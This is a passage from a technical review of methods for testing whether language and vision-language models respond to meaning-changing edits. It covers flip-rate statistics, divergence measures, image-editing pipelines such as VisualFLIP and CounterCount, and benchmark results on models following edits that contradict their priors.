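Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

and tests whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. This is a paired test. A vignette on which the model wavers after any edit adds a large change to both terms, and the two roughly cancel.

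The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues test it by bootstrapping. They draw vignettes at random, with repeats allowed, until they have a new set of the same size as the original. They keep both edited versions of each vignette together so that the comparison stays paired, then calculate the difference between the two flip rates. They repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often the difference is zero or below.

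A non-significant result doesn't prove that the edit has no effect. The MedPerturb tests had only 100 vignettes, and some of the control paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning slightly. That would make the answers to the controls change more than they should, and a real effect of the edit would be harder to detect.

Two edits with the same flip rate can also differ in the direction of their changes. Suppose a paraphrase changes ten answers from "yes" to "no" and ten from "no" to "yes", while a gender swap changes twenty from "yes" to "no". Both edits flip twenty answers, but only the gender swap shifts the answers toward "no" overall.

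Yang and colleagues tested for a directional effect in Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies. They swapped the gender terms in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked the model Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. The effect was highly significant, but the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the model was usually so confident that a shift of this size rarely changed its choice.

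The same issue limits another of their reanalyses, of DiscrimEval, a benchmark that looks for discrimination in decisions about people. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic changes had an effect that could be distinguished from that of a paraphrase, but these tests compared only how much the response changed, so they don't rule out a consistent shift in one direction.

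### Why probabilities reveal more than flips

If a model's probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit, its answer is still "yes", and the flip rate records nothing. Two other measures use the probabilities directly. Let P(k) be the probability that the model gives to option k before the edit and Q(k) the probability afterwards. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)).

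It is zero when the probabilities don't change, and it has no upper limit. It also gives different values depending on which version comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both versions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. If the probability of one of two possible answers drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the KL divergence is about 0.073 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.021.

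Yang and colleagues compared the measures in simulations where they controlled the size of the true effect. When the effect was moderate, the Jensen-Shannon test usually detected it, while the flip-rate test detected it only slightly more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. Flip rates do especially badly when a model nearly always gives the same answer. In the MedPerturb tests, the smaller Llama model was asked whether patients needed resources such as lab tests and answered "yes" for 99 of 100, so hardly any answers were close to changing.

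These measures need the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release, and they don't suit long free-form answers. They also measure how much the probabilities change, not whether the model reaches the correct answer. If the edit adds a fourth cup and the model's probability of "three" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model has probably picked up something from the edit, but it still gives the wrong answer.

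A directional score can show whether the answer at least shifted in the right direction. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses 355 pairs of construction-site images. Each pair has a "near" and a "far" image of the same scene, and the near image is the hazardous one. The paper reports how often the model gives the near image the higher hazard score, and the average difference between the two scores. A model that ignores distance would rank about half the pairs correctly, with an average difference of zero.

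### When the edit should change the answer

The gender edits in the medical tests should not have changed the answer, so general instability makes a model look biased in those tests. In a sensitivity test, the same instability makes a model look good, because some of its answers will change after the edit even if it does not take the fourth cup into account. A control edit prevents both errors.

Yang and colleagues include one test of this kind. They swapped the gender terms as before but asked, "Is this patient male?", so the edit now changed the gold answer. The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. The larger one changed its answer in 96% of cases after the swap and in none after a paraphrase. When the edit made the patient one year older, the flip rate was no higher than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a strong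 response to meaning, though this question is very easy.

For images, Zhu and colleagues compared edits to the decisive evidence with edits of the same size elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the decisive edits, but also after 40% of the irrelevant ones. Subtracting gives 41 points. This probably understates how often the model responded to the evidence, because some of the answers that changed for good reason would also have changed by accident. Suppose it responds to the decisive edit in a share s of pairs and otherwise changes its answer at the control rate. Then

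0.81 = s + (1 − s) × 0.40,

which gives s ≈ 0.68. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two kinds of edit cause accidental changes equally often.

A model's accuracy limits its control flip rate. When the gold answer stays the same, a model that is right both times can't have changed its answer, so every change involves at least one error. If A is the model's average accuracy over the two versions, its control flip rate can be at most 2(1 − A), or 10% for a model with 95% accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* accounts for a similar limit by dividing each model's flip rate by the highest rate possible at its accuracy.

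Pair accuracy needs a control for a different reason. Random changes in a model's answers can make it fail a pair it would otherwise have solved, though they give it little undeserved credit because they seldom produce two correct answers. If a model gets both answers right in 40% of edited pairs and 95% of control pairs, the edit is probably the problem. If it gets both right in only 45% of control pairs, it often fails these questions whether or not the gold answer changes.

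### Correcting for guesses made without the image

A tester can also remove the image and see how much of the model's accuracy remains. The simplest measure divides accuracy without the image, called blind accuracy, by accuracy with it. This overstates what the model can do without looking, because guessing earns some correct answers in both conditions. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected from guessing:

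chance-corrected blind retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

For multiple-choice questions, chance is set to the average of 1/k over all the questions, where k is the number of options in each question, and for free-form answers it is set to zero.

They applied the measure to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on two sets of questions about images. BLINK tests visual perception, and MathVerse tests mathematics with diagrams. The MathVerse figures cover only its multiple-choice questions.

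| | Accuracy with image | Blind accuracy | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The model seems to rely on the image equally little on BLINK and MathVerse when measured by the raw ratio. After the correction for guessing, it keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK without the image and about two thirds on MathVerse. Many BLINK questions have few options, so guessing accounts for most of the model's score without the image. The corrected BLINK figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.45), but its interval doesn't overlap with the one for MathVerse (0.57 to 0.74).

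Retention, the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains without the image, depends heavily on the value chosen for chance. Ye and colleagues calculated it with two values for HallusionBench, which consists of yes/no questions. With chance set to 0, as for free-form answers, retention is 0.79. With chance set to 0.5, it is −0.26, because the model's accuracy without the image is below 50%.

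Even 1/k is too low a floor if the correct option is in one position more often than in the others, because a model that always picks that position will beat random guessing. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that on one task with three options, always choosing the same position could score 0.39, compared with the 0.33 expected from random guessing, and several small models did almost exactly that. If the true floor on BLINK were 0.40 instead of 0.377, the corrected retention would fall from 0.27 to about 0.10.

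The ratio also becomes unreliable when the model barely beats chance with the image. On one set of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B beat chance by only 0.026, and its corrected retention was −2.4, with a confidence interval from about −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance on the same questions even with the image, which leaves the ratio undefined.

Edited pairs avoid part of this problem, because a model that repeats its answer has a pair accuracy of zero, however many options there are. Ye and colleagues confirmed this on 600 pairs of plots, where the task was to give the coordinate of a named point. Without the image, Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B got no pairs right, although on ordinary free-form questions Gemma-3 had kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B about half.

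## How are images edited so that the right answer changes, and do models follow the edit?

An edit for an image-based sensitivity test should change as little of the picture as possible, so that the tester knows which evidence the model followed or missed. It must also definitely change the correct answer, because a model that keeps its answer is mistaken only if that answer has become wrong. These two requirements conflict. Adding a small cup at the back of a crowded table changes few pixels, but people may disagree about whether they can see it. Using a photograph of a different table with ten cups makes the new answer obvious, but it also changes the lighting, dishes and background.

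### Four ways to make an edited pair

Goyal and colleagues searched for pairs of similar photographs that have different answers to the same question. Both photographs are real, so neither contains traces of editing. But photographs of two different tables, for example, differ in many ways at once, so a tester can't tell which difference a model responded to.

Mirroring a photograph gives more control when the question is about left and right. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips images horizontally and swaps "left" and "right" in the gold answers. The new answer is certain and the objects keep their proportions, but nearly every pixel moves and any writing is reversed. The paper uses these pairs to trace how visual information travels through a model, so it keeps only pairs that the model answers correctly both before and after the flip. This means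 the pairs can't show how often models miss the change.

A program can also draw both pictures from a written description of a scene. To add a cup, it adds one line to the description and draws the picture again. Nothing else changes, and the program can calculate each picture's gold answer from its description. Most such pictures are diagrams, grids or simple shapes, though, so a model may do better or worse on photographs.

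Removing an object from a photograph leaves the rest of the real scene intact. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made 1,727 edited images from 500 photographs of everyday scenes and asked questions such as "Is there an apple in this image?" One model outlined the object, and another filled the hole with plausible background (inpainting). The outlines left out shadows, and sometimes part of the object remained. A leftover tail, for example, would still indicate a cat, so people sorted the results and retouched or discarded the faulty ones.

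The models in that test are now out of date, but the results show why the test needed pairs. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.9% of all the questions correctly. When an object had been removed, it answered correctly for both versions of the image only 24.3% of the time, and in 72.0% of cases it answered "yes" both before and after the removal. Removal is a biased edit because it can only change the right answer from "yes" to "no" or lower a count. A model that tends to answer "yes" will therefore fail nearly every such pair, while a tendency to answer "no" will give the right answer for the edited image even if the model doesn't use the image.

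*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) automates object removal. A vision-language model names a small object, and an image-editing model removes it. A program then rejects the edited image if more than 20% of the pixels changed or less than half of the changed area lies on the named object. 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another passed. In a manual audit of 141 examples, about one in eight still had a faulty edit or a wrong description of it.

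To measure how much the editing itself affects a model's answers, the same paper had the editor re-render 500 of the photographs as a control, with instructions to preserve everything. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer for 3.6% of these images and for 9.4% of the images with an object removed. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. Re-rendering alone could therefore account for more than a third of the changes after object removal without step-by-step reasoning, and more than half with it. The flip rates after removal are low partly because the naming model chose objects without seeing the question, so many removals left the gold answer as it was. That suits a paper about whether models' explanations mention what influenced them, but it would be a flaw in a sensitivity test.

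An image-editing model can also follow a written instruction such as "add a fourth cup", which allows many more kinds of edit. The instruction has to make the new answer certain. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives a vision-language model a multiple-choice question and asks it to pick a wrong option that a single local edit would make correct, rejecting any option that would leave two plausible answers. An image-editing model then completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempted edits for about 643 yuan, so large sets of pairs of original and edited images are now cheap to make.

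Image generators don't always make the requested edit. For example, a generator asked for a five-legged dog may draw four legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that its rejected images fit a pattern in which generators favour familiar attributes, although some were merely ambiguous or of poor quality. The paper also passes the unedited images through the same generator, with instructions to keep the scene and the answer, so that a model can't use traces of the generator to tell the two sets apart.

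A program can check which part of an image an edit changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the object that should change and requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. For an added object, the program has to draw the outline on the edited image, because the original doesn't contain the object. This check catches stray changes, but an edit that adds two cups instead of one in the right place could still pass, so someone has to confirm the new answer separately.

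| Route | Control over the change | Realism | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural look-alikes | Low | High | Many differences besides the one that matters |
| Drawing from a description | Nearly complete | Low | Results may not carry over to photographs |
| Removing an object | Moderate | High if the removal is clean | Leftover shadows and fragments; answers change in one direction only |
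| Instructing an image editor | Moderate | Usually high | Ignored instructions, unrequested changes, a pull toward familiar scenes |

### How VisualFLIP builds its pairs

A program drew 515 of VisualFLIP's 687 image pairs. The other 172 were made by instructed edits to pictures from MathVision, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues call these "real-image" pairs because the originals already existed, but most are diagrams rather than photographs.

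They first dropped the MathVision problems that a model could probably answer from the text alone. These were the problems where replacing the whole picture with noise barely changed the model's probabilities for the answer options. They then built each pair in five steps.

1. They find the decisive evidence. For a drawn pair, the program fills in one of 13 templates, so it already has a list of every object, position and value. For a MathVision picture, a vision-language model writes such a list, with entries like "left tray, weight=8kg", and a person corrects it where necessary.
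2. They plan an edit to one item that the answer depends on. It may change a count, such as the number of tiger faces in a cluttered scene, or an attribute, such as the weight in the tray. It may instead change a position, such as the order in which a pencil line passes a set of shapes, or a rule, such as the angle of a mirror that directs a laser beam. The plan for a MathVision picture also lists what must stay the same.
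3. They derive the new gold answer. The program calculates it for drawn pairs. For the others, a model works it out from the edited list, and its instructions are to reject the picture if no small edit leads to a single new answer.
4. They produce the images. The program draws both versions from its two lists. For a MathVision picture, a model shortens the plan to a sentence or two about what should change and what should not, without mentioning any answers, and an image editor carries it out.
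5. They check every pair by hand and discard those with blur, visible edges, editing noise or an unclear new answer.

In the last step, they also discard pairs that show "ceiling behavior", presumably pairs that models solve too easily. This makes the test better at separating strong models from weak ones, but it lowers every model's scores, so the results don't show how often models miss such changes in ordinary use.

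Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they checked for traces of editing by eye, without a formal annotator study or a measure of how visibly the two images differ. If an editor left a smudge beside a changed number, a model might respond to the smudge. The drawn pairs avoid this problem. Models also helped to choose and edit the pictures, which could favour related models in the test.

### How often models follow the edit

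The researchers tested 24 models in May 2026. They sent each image in a separate request and told the model to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 used their full internal reasoning, while the other models used a low default setting, so some of those might have done better with more time to reason.

The table below gives a selection. Its last column shows the share of all pairs in which the model repeated an answer that was right for only one of the two images. This share is calculated from the other three columns by multiplying the collapse rate by the share of pairs with at least one right answer, which is 2 × (accuracy per image) − (pair accuracy).

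| Model (year) | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Repeats, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 49.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 22% |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | 67.4% | 52.5% | 18.4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 11% |
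| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 87.3% | 80.2% | 6.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% | 7% |

Newer models follow these edits far more often. GPT-4o failed 76.7% of the pairs, and in nearly half of those failures it repeated an answer that was right for only one of the two images. GPT-5.5 failed 21.4% of the pairs, and about a quarter of those failures were repeated answers.

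Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models but a modest pair accuracy. It was right about exactly one image in 26% of pairs, and in those pairs it almost never gave the same answer for both images. This may be a result of the scoring rather than close attention to the image. If a model reaches the length limit before answering, the scoring records an empty answer, which can't count as a repeat. Zhu and colleagues warn that this lowers the collapse rate of models that often reach the limit, and Kimi K2.6 may be one of them.

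Overall scores also depend on the mix of edits. According to Zhu and colleagues, 273 of the pairs change an attribute, 150 a position, 146 a count and 118 a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.0% of the attribute pairs but only 43.2% of the counting pairs, so it would have scored lower on an even mix. GPT-5.5 solved 85.6% of the counting pairs but only 68.0% of the position pairs and 65.3% of the rule pairs. The four models with the highest pair accuracy all had their highest collapse rate when the edit changed a position, while GPT-4o had its highest, 61.7%, when the edit changed an attribute.

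Giving a small model tools to inspect the image made little difference. Five of the tested models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training to manipulate an image while reasoning, for example by zooming in. Their pair accuracies ranged from 7.1% to 10.6%, compared with 9.2% for the original. All five still had collapse rates above 42%.

### Do models miss the edit or ignore it?

A model may repeat its answer because it didn't detect a small edit. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took some of the drawn templates and changed more and more of the decisive elements. The collapse rate fell as the edits grew, for both counts and positions. It also varied by more than 30 points between types of task. Repeats were most common when models had to follow a path or work out which parts of a picture were connected, and less common in arithmetic. A model that didn't use the picture would repeat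 its answers just as often after a large edit, so at least some repeats depend on how easily a model can find the changed evidence.

The table shows results for five models tested with the control edits described earlier. The last column gives each model's flip rate corrected for accidental changes, using the same method as for GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Changed after a decisive edit | Changed after an irrelevant edit | Estimated response rate |
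|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% | 0.96 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% | 0.68 |

Qwen3.6-Plus nearly always changed its answer when it should have and almost never when it should not have. GPT-5-mini changed its answer second most often after decisive edits, but its lead over the three models below it disappears after accounting for its general instability.

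Zhu and colleagues supply control images for 140 of the 687 pairs, and the edits in those pairs may be easier for models to follow than the rest. Qwen3-VL-235B changed its answer in 76% of pairs in the control comparison, but in at most about 66% of the full set, since it repeated a partly correct answer in about 34% of those pairs.

### When both images appear in one conversation

A user may send a picture, ask a question, and then send a corrected picture with the same question. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by showing ten of the models the original image and then the edited one in a single conversation. They measured how often the second answer repeated the first.

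| Model | Collapse rate, separate requests | Repeated first answer, one conversation | Pair accuracy, separate requests | Pair accuracy, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 11.4% | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.3% | 14.2% | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.1% | 21.6% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6.8% | 39.2% | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 10.2% | 47.1% | 59.7% | 21.3% |
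| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 31.0% |

The two measures of repetition cover different sets of pairs, so the rise from 6.8% to 39.2% for Qwen3.6-Plus isn't an exact comparison. Pair accuracy is defined the same way in both settings and confirms the problem. It fell by 31 points for Qwen3.6-Plus and 38 for GLM-5V-Turbo. These models could answer the question about the edited image when they saw it alone, but they often failed after answering it for the original.

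By contrast, both of GPT-4o's scores improved. In a conversation, a model has access to its earlier answer and may repeat it, but it can also compare the two images. Repeating the question may also suggest that something has changed. The net effect evidently differs between models, and a tester who used only separate requests would have rated Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro about equally reliable.

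### An attempt to train models to use the evidence

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reduce collapse through training. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. They added a small reward for answers that depend on the decisive part of the image.

To calculate this reward, they added noise only to the decisive region of the picture. They used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for each word of an answer changed, and ranked the eight answers by the total. The answer that depended most on the region received a bonus of 0.10, and the one that depended least received a penalty of 0.10. These adjustments are too small to make a wrong answer score better than a right one. The training used 10,000 examples from REF-L4, a dataset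 that marks the relevant object in each picture with a box.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average of the four kinds of edit | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 48.8% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 12.2% | 44.1% |
| Also rewarded for using the decisive region | 13.7% | 42.6% |

Roughly three quarters of the improvement came from the ordinary reward for correct answers. The published summary gives a collapse rate of 53.0% before training, which makes the gain look larger, but that figure is weighted by the number of pairs in each of the four kinds of edit, and the other two figures aren't. When all three are calculated the same way, the new reward lowered the collapse rate by 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues trained one small model with one random seed, so a difference this small could be chance.

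The extra reward helped most with attributes, where the collapse rate fell from 50.4% to 45.3%. On rule changes, the model did slightly worse than with the ordinary reward alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a box around an object doesn't cover a rule, such as the axis of a mirror, so masking the box teaches the model nothing about it.

### Missing partners and contradictory pictures

Some edits are hard for models to follow because the rest of the scene suggests the old answer. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of labelled photographs for objects that often appear together, such as a skateboard and its wheels, and removed one of the two, which they call relational erasure. A language model wrote the editing instructions, an image editor carried them out, and people checked the images and questions.

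The best open model that answered directly, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, got 64.5% of the questions right. The newer Qwen3.5-27B got 48.0%. Some of the difficulty comes from how the questions are worded. One asks whether there are "wheels or chicken wings" under the skateboard, and the correct answer is "neither". Models averaged 31.6% on questions of this type but 57.8% on direct ones. The wording implies that one of the two things must be present, so a model could fail even if it saw that the wheels were gone. The score counts only answers on edited images, so it doesn't show whether a model recognised the wheels before the edit.

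In another task, alteration tracing, Zhou and colleagues showed models both images and asked what had changed. They used scenes with more than 15 objects and moved, removed, added or replaced one that covered less than 20% of the picture. Qwen3.5-27B answered 79.9% of these questions correctly, and 73.7% when it reasoned step by step. A language model sorted the wrong answers that models gave after reasoning, and the most common cause it identified was treating the two images as the same.

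Average accuracy was 50.4% without a hint. It rose to 63.7% when the question named the kind of change, but fell to 44.6% when the question gave the location. The question format may partly explain the difference. In the published examples, the location hint comes with an open question and the other hint with a multiple-choice question, and models did much worse on open questions throughout the test.

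Spotting a difference between two images is also a different skill from answering correctly about one of them. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) showed models the original and edited images together and asked about the altered feature. Seeing both often helped when the change was easy to compare, such as a change in the number of objects, but some models relied even more on their prior knowledge.

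An edit can also make a question impossible to answer. For *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the image editor Gemini-3-Pro-Image to create pictures that contradict each other, then gave them to a model as part of the same question. The correct response is to point out the contradiction. A model that answers from one of the two pictures without doing so gets no credit, even if its answer changes.

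Li and colleagues checked the edits more formally than Zhu and colleagues did. For each example, two models that hadn't created it judged whether it contained the intended flaw and was unanswerable, which reduced about 12,000 candidates to 4,832. Human annotators then cut these to 3,146. On average, the 14 tested models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases. But that figure covers twelve kinds of flaw, including missing images and vague wording, so we can learn little from it about edited images in particular.

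### Replacing the image while the model is answering

Models that reason at length often write phrases such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether a model uses the image when it writes this. Their method, VisualSwap, lets a model reason about one picture, adds a sentence about checking the image again, and replaces the picture before the model continues. The second picture has a different correct answer, but the model still has its earlier reasoning about the first.

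The test has 800 image pairs based on four sets of mathematics and university-level questions. Annotators chose the detail that determined the answer, told an image editor how to change it, and revised the result until it met their standards. They kept both images at the same resolution so the model would receive the same number of visual tokens. Three automatic measures confirmed that the images were similar, and a separate study found that people could reliably see the differences. The models scored within 6.3 points on the two versions when they saw each alone, so a harder picture can't explain a large drop after the swap.

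The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Thinking" versions write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In the last column, the user asks the model to check the image again after the swap.

| Model | No swap | Swapped while answering | Swapped, then asked by a user to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
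| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The 235B Thinking model lost 54.6 points when the image changed during its answer, but recovered nearly all of them when a user told it to look again. It could therefore still read the new image despite the long preceding text. When the model itself wrote that it would check the image, this did not have the same effect. The test excludes closed models because their providers don't let anyone swap an image partway through an answer and have the model continue from its existing text.

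Longer reasoning seems to make the problem worse. When Shi and colleagues varied how much of the 235B Thinking model's original reasoning they kept, its accuracy fell steadily from 88.8% with none of it to 34.1% with all of it. Thinking versions usually lost much more accuracy than Instruct versions. One exception was OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 21.8 points, compared with 19.3 for its base model.

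The swap is artificial because a picture doesn't normally change while a model is answering. Relying on earlier notes is therefore usually sensible. Shi and colleagues made the test somewhat more natural by swapping the image at a point where the model had written, unprompted, a phrase about checking. Accuracy was about the same or lower, which shows that such a phrase is poor evidence that the model has used the image again.

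They also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. Attention to the image rose only slightly after the model's own sentence about checking, and usually about twice as much after a user's request. Artificially doubling attention to the image raised accuracy after a swap from 36.6% to 54.8% for the 8B Thinking model and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version, so low attention to the image contributes to the failure. But both models still scored well below their accuracy without a swap, so either doubling the attention isn't enough or something else also makes them rely on their earlier reasoning.

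## What happens when an edited image contradicts what the model already knows?

Adding a fifth leg to a picture of a horse contradicts what a model has learned about horses, whereas adding a fourth cup to a table contradicts nothing, because a table can hold any number of cups. When the model is asked how many legs the horse has, its language prior strongly favours "four" while the picture supports "five". To follow the edit, the model has to override an answer that is right for nearly every other horse, which makes this test harder than one with an ordinary edit.

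It also makes failures easier to interpret. A model that answers "six" has probably miscounted, but one that answers "four" has given the same answer it would have given without the image. Tests of this kind therefore report both accuracy and a bias rate, which is the share of answers about edited images that match the familiar fact.

### Making a five-legged animal

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built seven kinds of image. For the animals, a language model listed 100 well-known species, and the image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash made a side view of each and then added a leg. People kept only the pictures with a clear extra leg, leaving 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. Image generators also made the logos, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Code drew the flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned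 grids.

Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* gives the image editor the exact total number of legs instead of the number to add, which at least makes the intended correct answer explicit.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images for *CounterCount*. For each pair, an image generator drew a normal subject and then changed one count, for example by giving a parrot four legs or a car six wheels. People inspected every pair and had the generator try again until the new count was clear. The researchers kept most counts small because models often miscount large numbers even when no familiar fact is involved.

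### The results of 2025

Vo and colleagues first showed five leading models of early 2025 66 unedited images. All five recognised every subject and gave the correct, familiar answer every time. The table shows their average results on the edited images.

| Subject | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
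| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% |

Two of these rows need separate treatment. The illusion questions allow only "yes" or "no", and the figures include the original illusions as well as the altered ones. Without the illusion row, average accuracy is 11.4%. In the grids, one cell breaks a pattern that the other cells follow, so the "familiar" answer comes from the rest of the picture rather than from general knowledge.

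Telling the models to look carefully barely helped. An instruction to set aside prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 18.9%. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it to 19.8%.

Stronger hints had mixed effects. Vo and colleagues showed two models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but about three quarters of the test animals had five legs, so a model could have scored well by answering "five" each time. The other model, o4-mini, gave the familiar answer only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but was still right only 8.3% of the time.

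Removing the background helped far more than asking the models to be careful. Average accuracy rose to 38.1%, and the bias rate fell to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background triggers the familiar answer. Part of the gain may also come from making the object easier to find, as when a small logo is isolated from a photograph of a car.

### Newer models

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 30.7%. It counted the chess pieces correctly in 84.7% of cases but the animals' legs in only 4.8%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* reports a similar gap between categories. On edited images, GPT-5 correctly answered 85.1% of the questions in the industrial category but 15.1% of the counting questions, and 84.5% of its counting answers followed prior knowledge.

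In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with four answer options per question and reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones, so pair accuracy must be between 41.1% and 49.5%. The models gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the edited images and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so most errors were not random miscounts.

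Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on edited ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored higher on the edited images, so a tester who used only normal images would have picked a model that did worse on edited ones.

The rise from 17% in the earlier test to nearly 50% in *CounterCount* doesn't measure progress, because Vo and colleagues usually changed a count by one, while *CounterCount* includes much larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. *CounterCount*'s multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since its models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

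When Alzahrani and colleagues had four open models reason before answering, average accuracy on edited images rose by only 3.8 points. They didn't test the two closed models this way, so those models might gain more.

### "A horse" or "this horse"?

An unchanged answer is a mistake only if the question is about the picture.

| | "How many legs does a horse have?" | "How many legs does this horse have?" |
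|---|---|---|
| Normal horse | Four | Four |
| Horse with an added leg | Four | Five |

Adding a fifth leg to a picture of a four-legged animal is a meaning-preserving edit if the question is how many legs that kind of animal usually has, so a model that keeps answering "four" is right. The same edit is meaning-altering if the question is how many legs the animal in the picture has. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour "this" strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. The paper analyses only cases where the model answered both questions correctly, so it shows that models can distinguish the two wordings but not how often they do.

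The main counting tests ask about the picture. Vo and colleagues used both "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The second more plainly asks the model to look, but average accuracy was only 1.2 points higher with it. Alzahrani and colleagues asked about "this parrot", then replaced the name with "this animal" in case the word "parrot" was prompting the answer "two". Accuracy hardly changed. In these tests, the models seem to have recognised the animal from the picture and given its usual number of legs.

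### Telling the model which source to use

A model should also be able to ignore the image when asked. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities with 3,049 edited images that contradict common knowledge about colour, count, size, weight, or place and time. They asked each question twice about the same image, telling the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it, so the correct answer changed with the instruction.

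Both kinds of failure occurred. In one published example, a model that should have considered only the image answered "4" when asked how many legs a horse had, though the pictured horse had an abnormal number. Li and colleagues call this a prior-dominant failure. In another, the model should have ignored a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, but it answered "red" when asked for the rind's colour, which they call a context-dominant failure.

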